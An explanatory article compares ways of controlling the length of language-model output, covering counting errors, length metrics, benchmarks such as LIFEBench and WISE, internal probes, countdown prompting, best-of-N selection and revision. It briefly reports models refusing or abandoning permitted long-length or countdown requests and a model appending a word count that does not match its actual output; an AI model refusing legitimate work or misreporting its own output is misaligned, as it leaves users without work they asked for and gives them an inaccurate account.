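# Controlling the Length of Language Model Output: Training and Decoding Methods Compared with Prompting

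## What length control requires and why models miss the target

Length control means getting a language model to produce text of a chosen length, such as a 200-word summary, a product title of at most 80 characters, or a report of at least 3,000 words. Editors and students ask for specific lengths, and programs need them when they insert a model's text into a form or web page with limited room. Models tend to follow such requests only roughly, and a request for 200 words can easily produce 150 or 280.

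### Tokens and the end token

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, often a whole word or part of one, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. At each step, the model reads the prompt and everything it has written so far, then gives each token in the vocabulary a probability. A small program picks one token and appends it to the text. The output ends when the program picks the end token, a vocabulary entry that stands for no text.

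A language model generates text one token at a time until it produces an end token, so the length of an answer is not fixed in advance. The probability of the end token at each step depends on the text so far. The only other way to stop generation is from outside the model. An operator can set a maximum number of tokens, and the program then cuts the text off at that point, even in the middle of a sentence.

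People ask for a length in words or characters, but the model works in tokens. A short common word is usually one token and an unusual surname may be four, so the same paragraph has a different length in each unit. The model's input is a list of integers, not letters, as Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) stress in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. To track characters, it has to learn how long each token is and add up the lengths.

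A length requirement should state how words are counted, because tools count them differently. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a large test of length instructions in English and Chinese, counts English words and Chinese characters. Its search pattern for an English word accepts letters, digits and apostrophes but not hyphens, so it counts "well-known" as two words, while most word processors count it as one. This difference hardly matters for a rough target, but it can determine whether an answer meets an exact one.

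### Three requirements that sound alike

Controlling length can mean setting a length for each request, such as 200 words for one answer and 50 for the next. It can also mean making answers shorter on average, usually to save money or time, with no target for any single answer. Or it can mean staying within a hard limit, such as a database field that holds at most 280 characters.

Solving one of these problems often doesn't solve the others. A model trained to be terse will still miss a 200-word request, and will now probably miss it by writing too little. A hard limit needs a program that counts, because even a model that stays within the limit 98% of the time sometimes breaks it. The simplest way to enforce a hard limit is to cut the text off, but this can sharply reduce accuracy. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a hard token budget on grade-school maths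 problems. At around 200 tokens, only 6% of answers were right, compared with about 63% when a second model steered the first towards finishing at a similar length.

A request for a given length can set an exact target, an upper bound or a lower bound. Zhang and colleagues test all three, at ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words. Upper bounds are by far the easiest to meet, since even a twelve-word reply satisfies "at most 200 words". GPT-4o averaged 97 out of 100 on their upper-bound requests and 49 on the exact ones.

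A good upper bound should leave enough room for a decent answer but be low enough to rule out some longer ones. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) sets such limits for a benchmark of 802 general prompts. It collects answers to each prompt from three strong models and uses the length of the shortest as the limit, so at least one capable model has already completed the task within that length.

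### Measuring a miss

The exact-match rate is the share of outputs whose length equals the target. It is easy to understand but very strict, because with a target of 200 words, an output of 199 words counts as a miss just as one of 20 words does. Some researchers allow a margin of error. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepts any output within ten words or ten tokens of the target, so its match rates are higher than strict ones would be.

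Researchers usually measure compliance with an upper bound by the violation rate, the share of outputs that exceed the limit. A model that gave only one-word answers would have a violation rate of zero, so the rate means little without a measure of output quality.

Length deviation records how far off an output is:

length deviation = (output length − target) / target

For a target of 200 words, 260 words is a deviation of +0.3 and 140 words is −0.3. Averages have to use absolute values, because otherwise positive and negative deviations cancel. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 64-word target with one empty answer and one of 128 words, where the mean signed deviation is zero, as if both answers had hit the target. Even with absolute values, a single 2,000-word answer to a request for 16 words has a deviation of 12,400% and dominates the average.

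The Length Score avoids this by converting each deviation to a number between 0 and 100. For an exact target, the score is 100·e^(5 × deviation) when the text is too short and 100·e^(−2 × deviation) when it is too long. If the target is 200 words, a 260-word output scores 100·e^(−2 × 0.3), about 55, and a 140-word output scores 100·e^(5 × −0.3), about 22. If the target is an upper or lower bound, any output that satisfies it scores 100.

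| Output for a target of 200 words | Length deviation | Exact target | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 words | −0.3 | 22 | 100 | 22 |
| 200 words | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 260 words | +0.3 | 55 | 55 | 100 |

The two constants, 5 and 2, mean that a shortfall lowers the score as much as an excess two and a half times its size. For a 200-word target, answers of 180 and 250 words both score about 61. Zhang and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a user can delete surplus text but has to write missing text. That is sensible for a draft that someone will edit. For a submission form that limits abstracts to 200 words, excess is the worse error, so the upper-bound score or the violation rate is the better measure.

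Because of the asymmetry, a model can also score higher by aiming above the target. If its output lengths are spread evenly within 40 words of its aim, it gets its best average score on an exact 200-word target by aiming for about 217 words. This only raises the average from roughly 73 to 76, but tuning a model on this score still pushes its outputs to be slightly too long.

Different papers may also use "Length Score" for different quantities. *LARFT* (2026), which trains a model to count its own output, uses this benchmark but describes the score as the percentage of responses within an acceptable deviation, which is not what the formula above calculates.

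### Planning, counting and stopping

To write a 200-word text, a writer has to choose an amount of content that fits, keep a rough count, and end naturally near the target. In *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried to find where models go wrong. They split the task into identifying the units (what is one word?), counting them, planning how many go in each part, and matching the target length while keeping the text coherent. They then measured the error at each step for four models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B.

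To test how well the model identifies words, the researchers had it put a running number after every word of a given text and compared the last number with the true count. They then subtracted the error the model made on a string of the letter A, to separate recognising words from counting them. The remaining error was about 12 to 15% for words and 13 to 24% for tokens. Ordinary text doesn't mark where tokens begin and end, which would explain why a system built on tokens recognises words better.

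To test counting, Yuan and colleagues had the model number only every second word, then every fourth, and so on up to every 64th. Errors grew as the gaps widened. To test planning, they had the model allot words to each section and checked whether the allotments added up to the target, which they nearly always did. Aligning error was the gap between the target and the model's own count of what it had written. It was largest when the model numbered every word, because the constant numbering disrupted the prose and the text ended early.

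Yuan and colleagues attributed 48% of the total error to counting, 44.5% to identifying, about 7.5% to aligning and almost none to planning. The ranking is more believable than the percentages. They measured the errors on separate exercises and divided the overall miss in proportion, rather than fixing one ability and measuring how far the miss shrank. The planning test is also easy, since it checks whether a few numbers sum to 200. It doesn't cover the harder question of whether the point assigned to a 60-word section takes 60 words to make.

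Other evidence agrees that counting is weak. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, showed eleven models single sentences of one to ten units (words in English, characters in Chinese) and asked how many there were. They used 100 sentences at each length in each language, with no examples and no prompt to reason first. Accuracy was at least 95% for one or two units and on average below 20% at ten. The Chinese averages fall steadily:

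| Characters in the sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct counts (%) | 99 | 95 | 85 | 72 | 60 | 45 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 10 |

Part of this startling result may come from the wording of the question. It was "How many tokens are in the sentence above?", but the answer key gave the number of words or characters. A model that counted real tokens, or included the full stop, would be marked wrong without having miscounted, and longer sentences leave more room for such disagreements. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, Xie and Lee took the result seriously enough to build a prompt around it that makes the model write a visible countdown next to its words.

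Models are not much better at counting their own text. Xiao and colleagues collected 1,000 summaries of 100 to 400 tokens from three small open models, gave each summary back to the model that wrote it, and asked for its length. The estimates got worse as the texts got longer. Better estimates also went with better length control. Llama-3.1-8B estimated words much better than tokens, and it missed word targets by 33 words on average and token targets by 109 tokens. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is what one would expect if poor counting causes the misses.

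Zhang and colleagues had models append a word count to each answer. In the cases they highlight, models exceeded short targets but appended counts that were too low, and fell short of long targets but appended counts that were too high. GLM-4-9B-Chat appended the number given in the request regardless of how many words it had written, so such a count can't be used to check whether an answer met its target.

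Models that reason before answering can partly work around this. In a case study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, Zhang and colleagues saw the model draft an answer, count the words and revise. This helped somewhat with short targets but failed with long ones.

Models can also miss a length target by stopping too early. The end token becomes likely when a text reads as finished, and a tidy answer to a simple question may read as finished after 120 words. Zhang and colleagues found that models given very long targets sometimes broke off early or refused the task. At 8,192 words, these failures made up more than 10% of responses on average.

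### Length information inside the model

Research on the internals of language models suggests that they encode some information about length. At each token, a model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states. Researchers can fit a small regression, called a probe, to test whether those numbers predict a given quantity.

Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, used probes to predict how many tokens a model had written so far in a one-sentence summary. Predictions from the attention output of the second layer reached an R² of 0.99, where 1 is perfect, but this is less impressive given that transformers (the design behind nearly all current language models) already receive information about position. Their intervention was more informative. They multiplied a few length-related numbers in Llama-2-13B by a constant while the model wrote.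 One seven-word summary shrank to six words with a factor of 10 and grew to 19 with a factor of −10. On models with grouped-query attention, a newer variant that Llama 3 uses, the intervention had little effect until they fine-tuned the model.

The length still to come is harder to estimate than the length already written. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe to models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to estimate the length of the whole answer before the first token appeared. For Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems, the estimate was off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for always guessing the median. Surface features of the prompt, such as its length and vocabulary, were enough to achieve about half of that improvement. No predictor that uses only the prompt could do much better than the probe, because repeated answers to the same problem differed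 from one another by 30 to 35 tokens.

Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction moved the mean answer length from 227 tokens down to 155 or up to 283. This shows that the direction can change length, but not that the model uses this direction without intervention, and Merzouk and colleagues ran no comparison with a random direction. The maths prompts also named no length, so the probe recovered how long the answer was going to be rather than its distance from a requested length.

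Gurnee and colleagues did find such a distance in a different task. Claude 3.5 Haiku can continue text with a fixed line width and break each line in the right place. They found that the model internally tracks the number of characters since the last line break, estimates the line width, compares the two, and checks whether the next word would fit. Overwriting the internal count changed the line breaks accordingly, so in this task the model does use the information that the probe detects. The count is imprecise, with a typical error of about five characters, and becomes less precise as it grows.

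So a model can learn to count towards a limit. However, line-wrapped text is common in training data, every finished line shows the limit again, and the count restarts after at most 150 characters in these tests. A request for 200 words states the limit once, and the response then runs for a thousand characters or more with no reset. This is probably a large part of why the same mechanism does not keep the response to the requested length.

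## Measuring what a plain instruction achieves

The easiest way to control length is to state it in the prompt, so every other method has to do better than a plain instruction. Published scores give only a rough idea of how well a plain instruction works, because results vary with the model, task, language, target length and phrasing of the request. Anyone with a length requirement therefore needs to run a small test on their own requests.

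### Setting up a baseline

The test needs a fixed counting rule. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits text at spaces, which gives seven words for "Don't skip it: it's a well-known hymn". LIFEBench also splits at the hyphen, which gives eight. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* keeps the hyphenated word whole but splits "don't" and "it's" in two, which gives nine. The best rule is the one used by whatever will check the final text, such as a form's word counter or the editor's word processor. The count should cover the whole visible answer, including headings and any opening line like "Here is your summary".

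The test requests should come from real use, because results vary with task and language. In LIFEBench, 19 of the 26 models scored lowest on summaries among four task types, and nearly all the models did worse in Chinese than in English. With a target of 128, GPT-4o's output was on average 2% too short in English and 34% too long in Chinese. The targets should also cover the full range of lengths in use, because a model that does well at 200 words may fail badly at 20 or 4,000.

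Models choose tokens partly at random, so one output per request isn't enough. If about half the outputs hit the target, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for 100 independent outputs and about 6 for 300. Outputs for the same request tend to resemble each other, so 300 different requests narrow the margin more than 100 requests run three times. Repeats are still useful because they show whether trying again would help.

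For each output, the test should record whether it hit the target length and how far over or under it was. If a model always writes 15% too much, asking for fewer words may fix it, but that won't work for a model that misses equally often in both directions.

Raw responses are also worth keeping. Zhan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about three words on average whether the target was 8, 10 or 12. They had not saved the full responses, so they couldn't rule out that their own software had lost part of the text. They left both Gemini models out of their main results.

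### The same target in different words

Zhan and colleagues tested how much phrasing matters with WISE (Wording Invariance and Sensitivity Evaluation). They wrote 100 short factual or explanatory requests, each with a target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and expressed every target in several ways with the same meaning. They sent each version three times to thirteen models from seven providers. The table gives exact-match rates for six wordings, both averaged over the eleven models other than Gemini and for three individual models.

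| Wording | Eleven models (%) | Claude Opus 4.8 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5 | 82.3 | 62.7 | 54.7 |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1 | 80.3 | 56.7 | 52.7 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9 | 81.3 | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8 | 79.3 | 64.7 | 38.7 |
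| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 38.3 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9 | 79.0 | 43.0 | 4.7 |

Even the plainest wording produced the exact word count only half the time, although the average error was just 0.7 words. The worst wording in the table raised the average error to 3 words. A second round of tests included an even worse wording, "Use no word count except N", which produced the exact count only 18.7% of the time. About 9% of the answers to it had at most two words. When asked for five words on the chemical symbol for gold, GPT-5.5 wrote "Gold's chemical symbol is Au" under the plain wording and just "Au" under this one.

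These wordings are clumsy, but people understand them. Five annotators judged whether each one required exactly N words, and for every wording at least 90% of the judgments were yes. The annotators agreed unanimously that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required exactly N words, yet the models' exact-match rate was 12.2 points lower with it than with the plain wording.

Negative phrasing doesn't explain the whole effect. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain version, and some positive wordings did badly. Zhan and colleagues compared three positive wordings on nine models:

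- "Answer using exactly N words" had an exact-match rate of 54.9%.
- "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" had 48.2%.
- "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" had 36.7%.

They attribute the 18.2-point drop between the top and bottom of this list partly to the number coming later in the sentence. But the difference in position is small between the last two wordings, where the number comes tenth and then twelfth. The last wording also separates the number from the word "words", which could matter just as much. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

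The average also hides large differences between models. Moving the number to the end cut Claude Opus 4.8's score from 80.7% to 35.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 59.3% to 60.0% and GPT-5.5 from 58.3% to 56.7%. A baseline test should therefore try two or three natural wordings on the model that will produce the output. Otherwise a new method may seem better than prompting only because the prompt was badly worded.

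Allowing a range helped far more than any change of wording. When six of the models were given the same requests with a target of 8 to 12 words, they met it 89.4% of the time under the plain wording, compared with an average of about 47% on exact targets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed within the range every time, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini 97% of the time, Mistral Small 77%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 74%. If the real requirement allows a range, both the prompt and the scoring should include it.

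WISE covers lengths only up to 12 words, so it provides little evidence about paragraphs or reports. GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning switched off, so its scores may understate what it can do.

### From 16 to 8,192 words

LIFEBench covers a much wider range. Zhang and colleagues collected 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese: 120 open-ended questions, 120 creative writing tasks, 80 reasoning problems and 40 long documents to summarise. Each task is given with ten lengths and three kinds of target, making 10,800 requests per model.

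On exact targets, 23 of the 26 models had an average Length Score below 60. The exceptions were o3-mini with 75.4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode with 61.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 60.0. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are out of date, but it is still worth checking whether a newer model's accuracy changes with length in the same way. The next table shows the average absolute length deviation at five of the ten exact targets.

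| Model | 32 words | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 8,192 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2% | 6% | 8% | 16% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 51% | 9% | 15% | 26% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42% | 10% | 15% | 32% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 19% | 12% | 70% | 86% |

When asked for a few hundred words, these models typically missed the target by 6 to 20%. Beyond 1,000 words, some became far less accurate. GPT-4o wrote about 1,000 words on average when asked for 4,096 in English. The Claude models also had trouble with short lengths, mostly in Chinese. With thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet overshot Chinese requests for 32 characters by 38%, but was almost exactly right on average when asked for 32 English words.

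Models can usually meet a short minimum length but often miss a long one. Almost every model could write at least 512 words. Zhang and colleagues also asked for at least 32,768 words, or for roughly as much as the model's output limit allowed if that was less. Even in the longest tenth of their outputs, only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, reliably reached the target. Most of the others stopped far short of their advertised maximum length, so the advertised figure can't replace a test.

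### Targets in tokens

Developers sometimes set targets in tokens, because tokens determine cost and running time. In the *Length Value Model* paper, Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind LIFEBench, adapted that benchmark to tokens. They kept its tasks and scoring formula, set targets from 32 to 1,024 tokens, and measured each answer in the model's own tokens.

Closed models did poorly on the exact targets. GPT-5.4 scored 37.4, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 35.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3. The best result was 53.2, from Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking. Nearly all the errors came from writing too much. The closed models scored at least 98 on lower bounds but only between 51 and 78 on upper bounds, and their average deviation on exact targets was between 66% and 135%. An answer can't be more than 100% too short, so an average above 100% means that some answers were more than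 twice the target length.

Token targets are harder partly because models are worse at recognising and counting tokens than words, as the previous section showed. People also rarely state the length of a text in tokens, so training data probably contains few such examples.

Some models may treat tokens as words. English text has roughly 1.3 tokens per word, so a model that wrote exactly 500 words for a 500-token target would be about 30% over and score 55. Every closed model in the test scored lower than that, so this confusion alone can't explain scores in the thirties.

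These scores are not evidence that models have got worse since the original LIFEBench, because the two tests use different units and ranges of target lengths. GPT-4o, which appears in both, averages about 69 for exact targets from 32 to 1,024 words but 35.5 for the same range in tokens, so most of the gap comes from the change of unit. The token version also leaves out the very long targets that pull down the original averages. Even within the token test, 500 tokens is a different amount of text for each model, because each model divides text differently.

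### Upper bounds in 2024 and 2026

In 2024, strong models often exceeded simple word limits. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* added limits to two existing sets of prompts to make the length-instructed (LI) benchmarks AlpacaEval-LI, which has the 802 prompts described earlier, and MT-Bench-LI, which has 240 (80 questions with three limits each). Every prompt began with an instruction to answer in a given number of words or less. On AlpacaEval-LI, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit in 49.3% of its responses, GPT-4o in 39.0%, Claude 3 Opus in 37.0% and Llama-3-70B-Instruct in 10.2%.

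The paper also reports results for the same prompts without the length instruction, which show how much the instruction achieved. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limits 77.1% of the time, so the instruction prevented only about a third of the violations. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the instruction cut the rate from 84.2% to 10.2%. Running some requests with no length instruction adds little work to any baseline test.

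Newer models still vary a great deal in how well they keep to a length limit. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) had twenty models read long packets of documents and write military planning briefs. The prompt set a limit of 3,000 words, and a program cut off anything beyond it before grading. The study was about planning, but it also recorded each brief's length before the cut.

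| Model | Average words | Shortest to longest | Briefs over 3,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 1,482 to 2,668 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 2,146 to 2,504 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,392 | 2,111 to 2,826 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,034 | 2,503 to 3,517 | 17 of 30 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 3,315 | 2,703 to 4,429 | 23 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 2,846 to 7,069 | 27 of 30 |
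| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 4,326 to 6,940 | 30 of 30 |

Claude Fable 5.1 exceeded the limit in 39 of 50 briefs, even though a content filter cut nine short. Newer or more capable models are not necessarily better at staying within the limit, and models from one provider can differ as much as models from competing providers. Claude Sonnet 5 always stayed within the limit, while the more capable Claude Opus 5 almost never did.

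The instruction clearly shortened the output of GPT-6 Astra, which wrote about 7,100 words when the prompt set no limit. With the limit, it left 22% of the space unused on average. Stopping that far short may make answers worse in a task like this, where most of the failures that the graders could classify were omissions. A baseline for upper bounds should therefore record how much of the limit the answers use, as well as how often they exceed it.

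Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested only an upper limit on length, so their figures don't show how close GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 would come to exactly 200 or 3,000 words.

### How much hidden reasoning helps

Both versions of LIFEBench tested some models with and without the hidden reasoning that lets a model draft, count and revise before it answers. The table gives these models' average Length Scores on exact targets. Word and token scores are measured differently, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

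| Model | Unit | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Words | 48.4 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Words | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Words | 52.1 | 57.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Words | 55.4 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Tokens | 37.4 | 47.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tokens | 34.1 | 51.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Tokens | 35.5 | 53.2 |

The 2025 models gained at most 6 points, and one lost 4. The 2026 models gained 10 to 18, which could mean that newer models use their reasoning better or that token targets leave more room for improvement, but none of them came close to 100. Reasoning also left some very large misses. With thinking on, the average deviation of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 66% to 87% even though its score improved. The Length Score barely distinguishes large misses from very large ones, so this could happen if more answers landed near the target while the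 remaining misses grew.

The strongest evidence that reasoning helps is o3-mini's result at 16 words, where its average error was only 1%. A model can write a 16-word draft and count the words several times before answering. At 8,192 words, where each draft would be as long as a book chapter, o3-mini's error was 66%.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran five models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The briefs got longer as effort rose. Claude Sonnet 5's went from 1,584 words at low effort to 2,321 at high, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 4,922 to 5,453. Effort didn't change whether a model kept to the length limit. Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded it in every brief at every setting, and the other four models never did. Since effort changes length, the baseline test should use the same setting as the finished system.

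## Better prompts and repeated calls

Users who can only prompt a model can still control length better than they would with a plain instruction. A more elaborate prompt can make the model keep a written count within a single call, or a program can call the model several times, measure each answer, and keep or correct the best one. Most of the published tests used models from 2023 to 2025. Newer models often control length better without these methods, so they may gain less from them.

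### Writing with a countdown

CAPEL (Countdown-Aided Prompting for Exact Length) is the prompt that Xie and Lee designed to get around models' poor counting. It makes the model write a number before every word, starting at the target and falling by one each time. For a target of five words, the prompt includes this example of a correct answer:

`<5>Hello, <4>world! <3>How's <2>everything? <1>Great. <0>`

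A program then deletes the markers, which leaves "Hello, world! How's everything? Great." The latest marker shows how many words remain, so the model only has to subtract one each time and stop at zero. The countdown goes in steps of one because larger steps would force the model to count the words between markers. The rest of the prompt lists rules and typical mistakes, such as ending with a run of markers that have no words.

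Xie and Lee asked models for texts of 1 to 1,000 words on any topic. GPT-4.1 matched the requested length exactly 1.9% of the time with a plain instruction and 94.2% of the time with CAPEL. GPT-4.1 mini reached only 38.9% with CAPEL. The test is easy in one respect, because a model with no set topic can write about anything to reach the requested length.

MT-Bench-LI is harder because the answers also have to be useful. Xie and Lee turned its upper bounds into exact targets, which gave 175 test cases. They used a program to remove the markers from each answer, then had o4-mini grade it. The table shows their results for GPT-4.1. The last three methods, explained later in this section, call the model repeatedly.

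| Method | Exact-match rate (%) | Extra rounds | Judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 9.7 | 0 | 4.84 |
| CAPEL | 74.9 | 0 | 4.06 |
| Free draft, then CAPEL | 66.9 | 0 | 5.33 |
| Revision with an acceptance test | 32.0 | 11.6 | 4.23 |
| Revision with memory | 67.4 | 8.2 | 5.78 |
| Revision with both | 62.9 | 8.5 | 5.78 |

CAPEL made GPT-4.1 far more accurate on length but lowered the quality of its answers. Yuan and colleagues' finding that constant numbering disrupts prose may explain the drop. In the draft version, the model first writes a free answer and then rewrites it with the countdown in the same response. Its length accuracy was 8 points lower than CAPEL's, but it beat the plain instruction on both length and quality.

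The paper's abstract and text don't match these results. The abstract puts GPT-4.1's exact-match rate on this benchmark above 95%, and the text gives 96.3%, but two tables give 74.9%. The text also says that the draft version produces better answers than the repeated-call methods, but revision with memory scored 5.78 and the draft version scored 5.33. The draft version's advantage is that it needs only one call.

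### When the countdown fails

CAPEL raised the exact-match rate of all ten models that completed the MT-Bench-LI test, but it also increased the average error of six of them. Qwen3-8B hit the target 40.6% of the time instead of 2.3%, while its average error grew from 23 words to 464. With CAPEL, Qwen3-4B's news summaries hit their 50-word target 90.9% of the time, but its average error rose from about 7 words to 109, so the summaries that missed must have been off by about 1,200 words on average. CAPEL can therefore be riskier than a plain instruction unless a program catches such failures by checking the length of each answer before using it.

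Some models don't reliably follow the countdown. o4-mini sometimes refused or stopped after the first few markers, and its average length deviation on free-topic texts rose from 4% to 48%. Xie and Lee suspect that the countdown looked like an attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning. GPT-4o mini sometimes ignored the markers and wrote normally. Xie and Lee suggest keeping a list of such models and using a plain instruction for them.

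On LIFEBench's exact targets, CAPEL raised GPT-4.1's average Length Score from 62.9 to 85.9, but only 39.1% of the outputs had exactly the requested length. CAPEL also becomes less reliable as texts get longer. GPT-4o mini scored 40.5 at 4,096 words and 0.3 at 8,192. Each word needs its own marker, so a long answer takes many extra tokens to generate.

### Planning and counting before the answer

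*Plan-and-Write* (Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag, 2025) separates the counting from the finished answer. Its main prompt has the model write a numbered list of words up to the target, then turn the same words into a paragraph between two tags. A program extracts the paragraph. The model can smooth out the text in the second step, but it can also add or drop words. Another version has the model write an outline and a first draft, expand the draft, and count the words carefully.

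The experiment compared both planning prompts with two plain prompts on six models. Each model summarised a single document, Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders, at eight lengths from 20 to 5,000 words, with five attempts at each length. For each model, the table shows the average absolute length deviation of the better plain prompt and the better planning prompt.

| Model | Plain prompt (%) | Planning prompt (%) |
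|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.1 | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.6 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.1 | 22.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Large | 32.8 | 34.9 |

Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved by a large proportion. The smaller differences could easily be noise, since each figure comes from 40 summaries of the same letter. The choice between the two plain prompts often mattered more. For example, Claude 3 Haiku's deviation was 24.2% with one and 13.0% with the other.

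On a story-writing task, the plain prompt was more accurate for five of the six models. For one model, the planning prompt raised the average deviation from 20% to 84%. Akinfaderin and colleagues conclude that planning and counting help more with condensing a text than with inventing one. But in their story prompt, they asked the model to write an outline and expand it gradually, not to number its words. The result is evidence against that kind of planning, but it provides little evidence about whether counting helps.

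Simpler changes to the prompt can also help. Retkowski and Waibel (2025), in *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, had Llama-3-8B summarise video transcripts and news articles without extra training. They tried beginning the model's reply for it with a restatement of the length requirement. For 50-word summaries of transcripts, this cut the standard deviation of the lengths from 16.6 words to 4.9. The share of summaries within 10% of the target rose only from 75.6% to 79.7%, so the main benefit was that fewer summaries were very far from the target length.

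The same model was much better at counting sentences and bullet points. It wrote the requested number of sentences at least 96% of the time for targets up to five, and the requested number of bullet points at least 98% of the time for targets up to eight. This is useful when a layout depends on the number of items, but it doesn't control the number of words. Sentences averaged 50 words in one-sentence summaries and 22 words in eight-sentence summaries.

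### Choosing the best of several answers

The simplest repeated-call method is best-of-N selection, in which a program requests N answers to the same prompt and keeps the one closest to the target length. If each answer has a 0.3 probability of landing in the accepted range, the probability that at least one of eight independent answers does so is 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%.

The method takes far fewer attempts when the model is more accurate to begin with. A model that succeeds half the time, roughly the average that Zhan and colleagues found for short answers with a plain instruction, reaches the same 94% in four independent attempts.

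Answers to the same prompt are often not independent. Retkowski and Waibel measured how often the best of several summaries came within 10% of the target length. The last column of the table shows how often the best of eight would do so if the samples were independent and had the same single-sample success rate.

| Target | One sample (%) | Three samples (%) | Eight samples (%) | Eight if independent (%) |
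|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 80.0 | 98.4 | 99.9 | over 99.9 |
| 200 words | 28.7 | 53.1 | 74.2 | 93 |
| 50 tokens | 0.7 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 5.5 |

The shortfall at 200 words probably arises because some documents are harder than others. If the model has a 55% chance of hitting the target on half the documents and a 5% chance on the rest, its average is still 30%. But with eight samples per document, it succeeds on nearly all of the first half and only about a third of the second. That makes 67% overall, instead of the 94% expected if every document had a 30% chance.

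Best-of-N fails at the 50-token target for a different reason. The model wrote 136 tokens on average, so almost none of its answers were near 50. Even with fully independent samples, best-of-N would need more than 400 for a 95% chance of getting one within range. It can only choose among the lengths a model produces, so it does little for a model that consistently overshoots.

### Correcting the request

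A consistent error is easier to fix by changing the number in the prompt. Since Llama-3-8B handled words better than tokens, Retkowski and Waibel converted token targets into words at about 0.8 words per token. When they asked for 40 words instead of 50 tokens, the share of summaries within 10% of the token target rose from 0.8% to 51.8%. Choosing the best of three summaries then raised the share to 84.4%.

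They did the same for characters, dividing the target by 6.31, the average number of characters per word, counting spaces and punctuation. A 150-character target became 24 words, and the success rate rose from 7.0% to 52.1%. The conversion rates came from the transcripts but also worked on news articles, where the success rate for the same target rose from 24.0% to 65.6%.

Adjusting a word target works in much the same way. The model averaged 170 words when asked for 200, so Retkowski and Waibel fitted a curve to its past errors and asked for 250. The average rose to 209 words and the success rate from 26.8% to 49.5%. Also choosing the best of three samples raised the success rate to 83.2%.

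The same curve lowered the success rate where the model was already accurate. It raised a request for 100 words to 113, which cut the success rate from 84.0% to 61.7%. For a target of 150 characters, it raised the request from 24 words to 30, and the success rate fell from 52.1% to 4.3%. Any adjustment therefore needs testing at each length.

### Revising an answer that misses

Revision asks the model to change an answer that missed the target length instead of writing an unrelated new one. In Retkowski and Waibel's version, a program measures the length of each summary. If the length is more than 10% off target, the program sends the model the source text and the latest summary and asks for a revision.

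After five revisions, 63.3% of summaries were within range of the 50-token target and 92.8% were within range of the 200-word target. Best-of-eight reached only 5.4% and 74.2%, even though it uses eight calls and five revisions require at most six. Revision can gradually move an answer towards the target, so it also works when the first attempts are consistently too long.

The two methods work well together. When the program chose the best of three candidates at every step, five rounds of revision brought the success rates to 88.8% and 99.6%. As a judge, GPT-4o preferred summaries from best-of-N and from revision about as often as those from the plain prompt. Retkowski and Waibel compared summaries of similar length, so the result mainly shows that these methods didn't make the writing worse.

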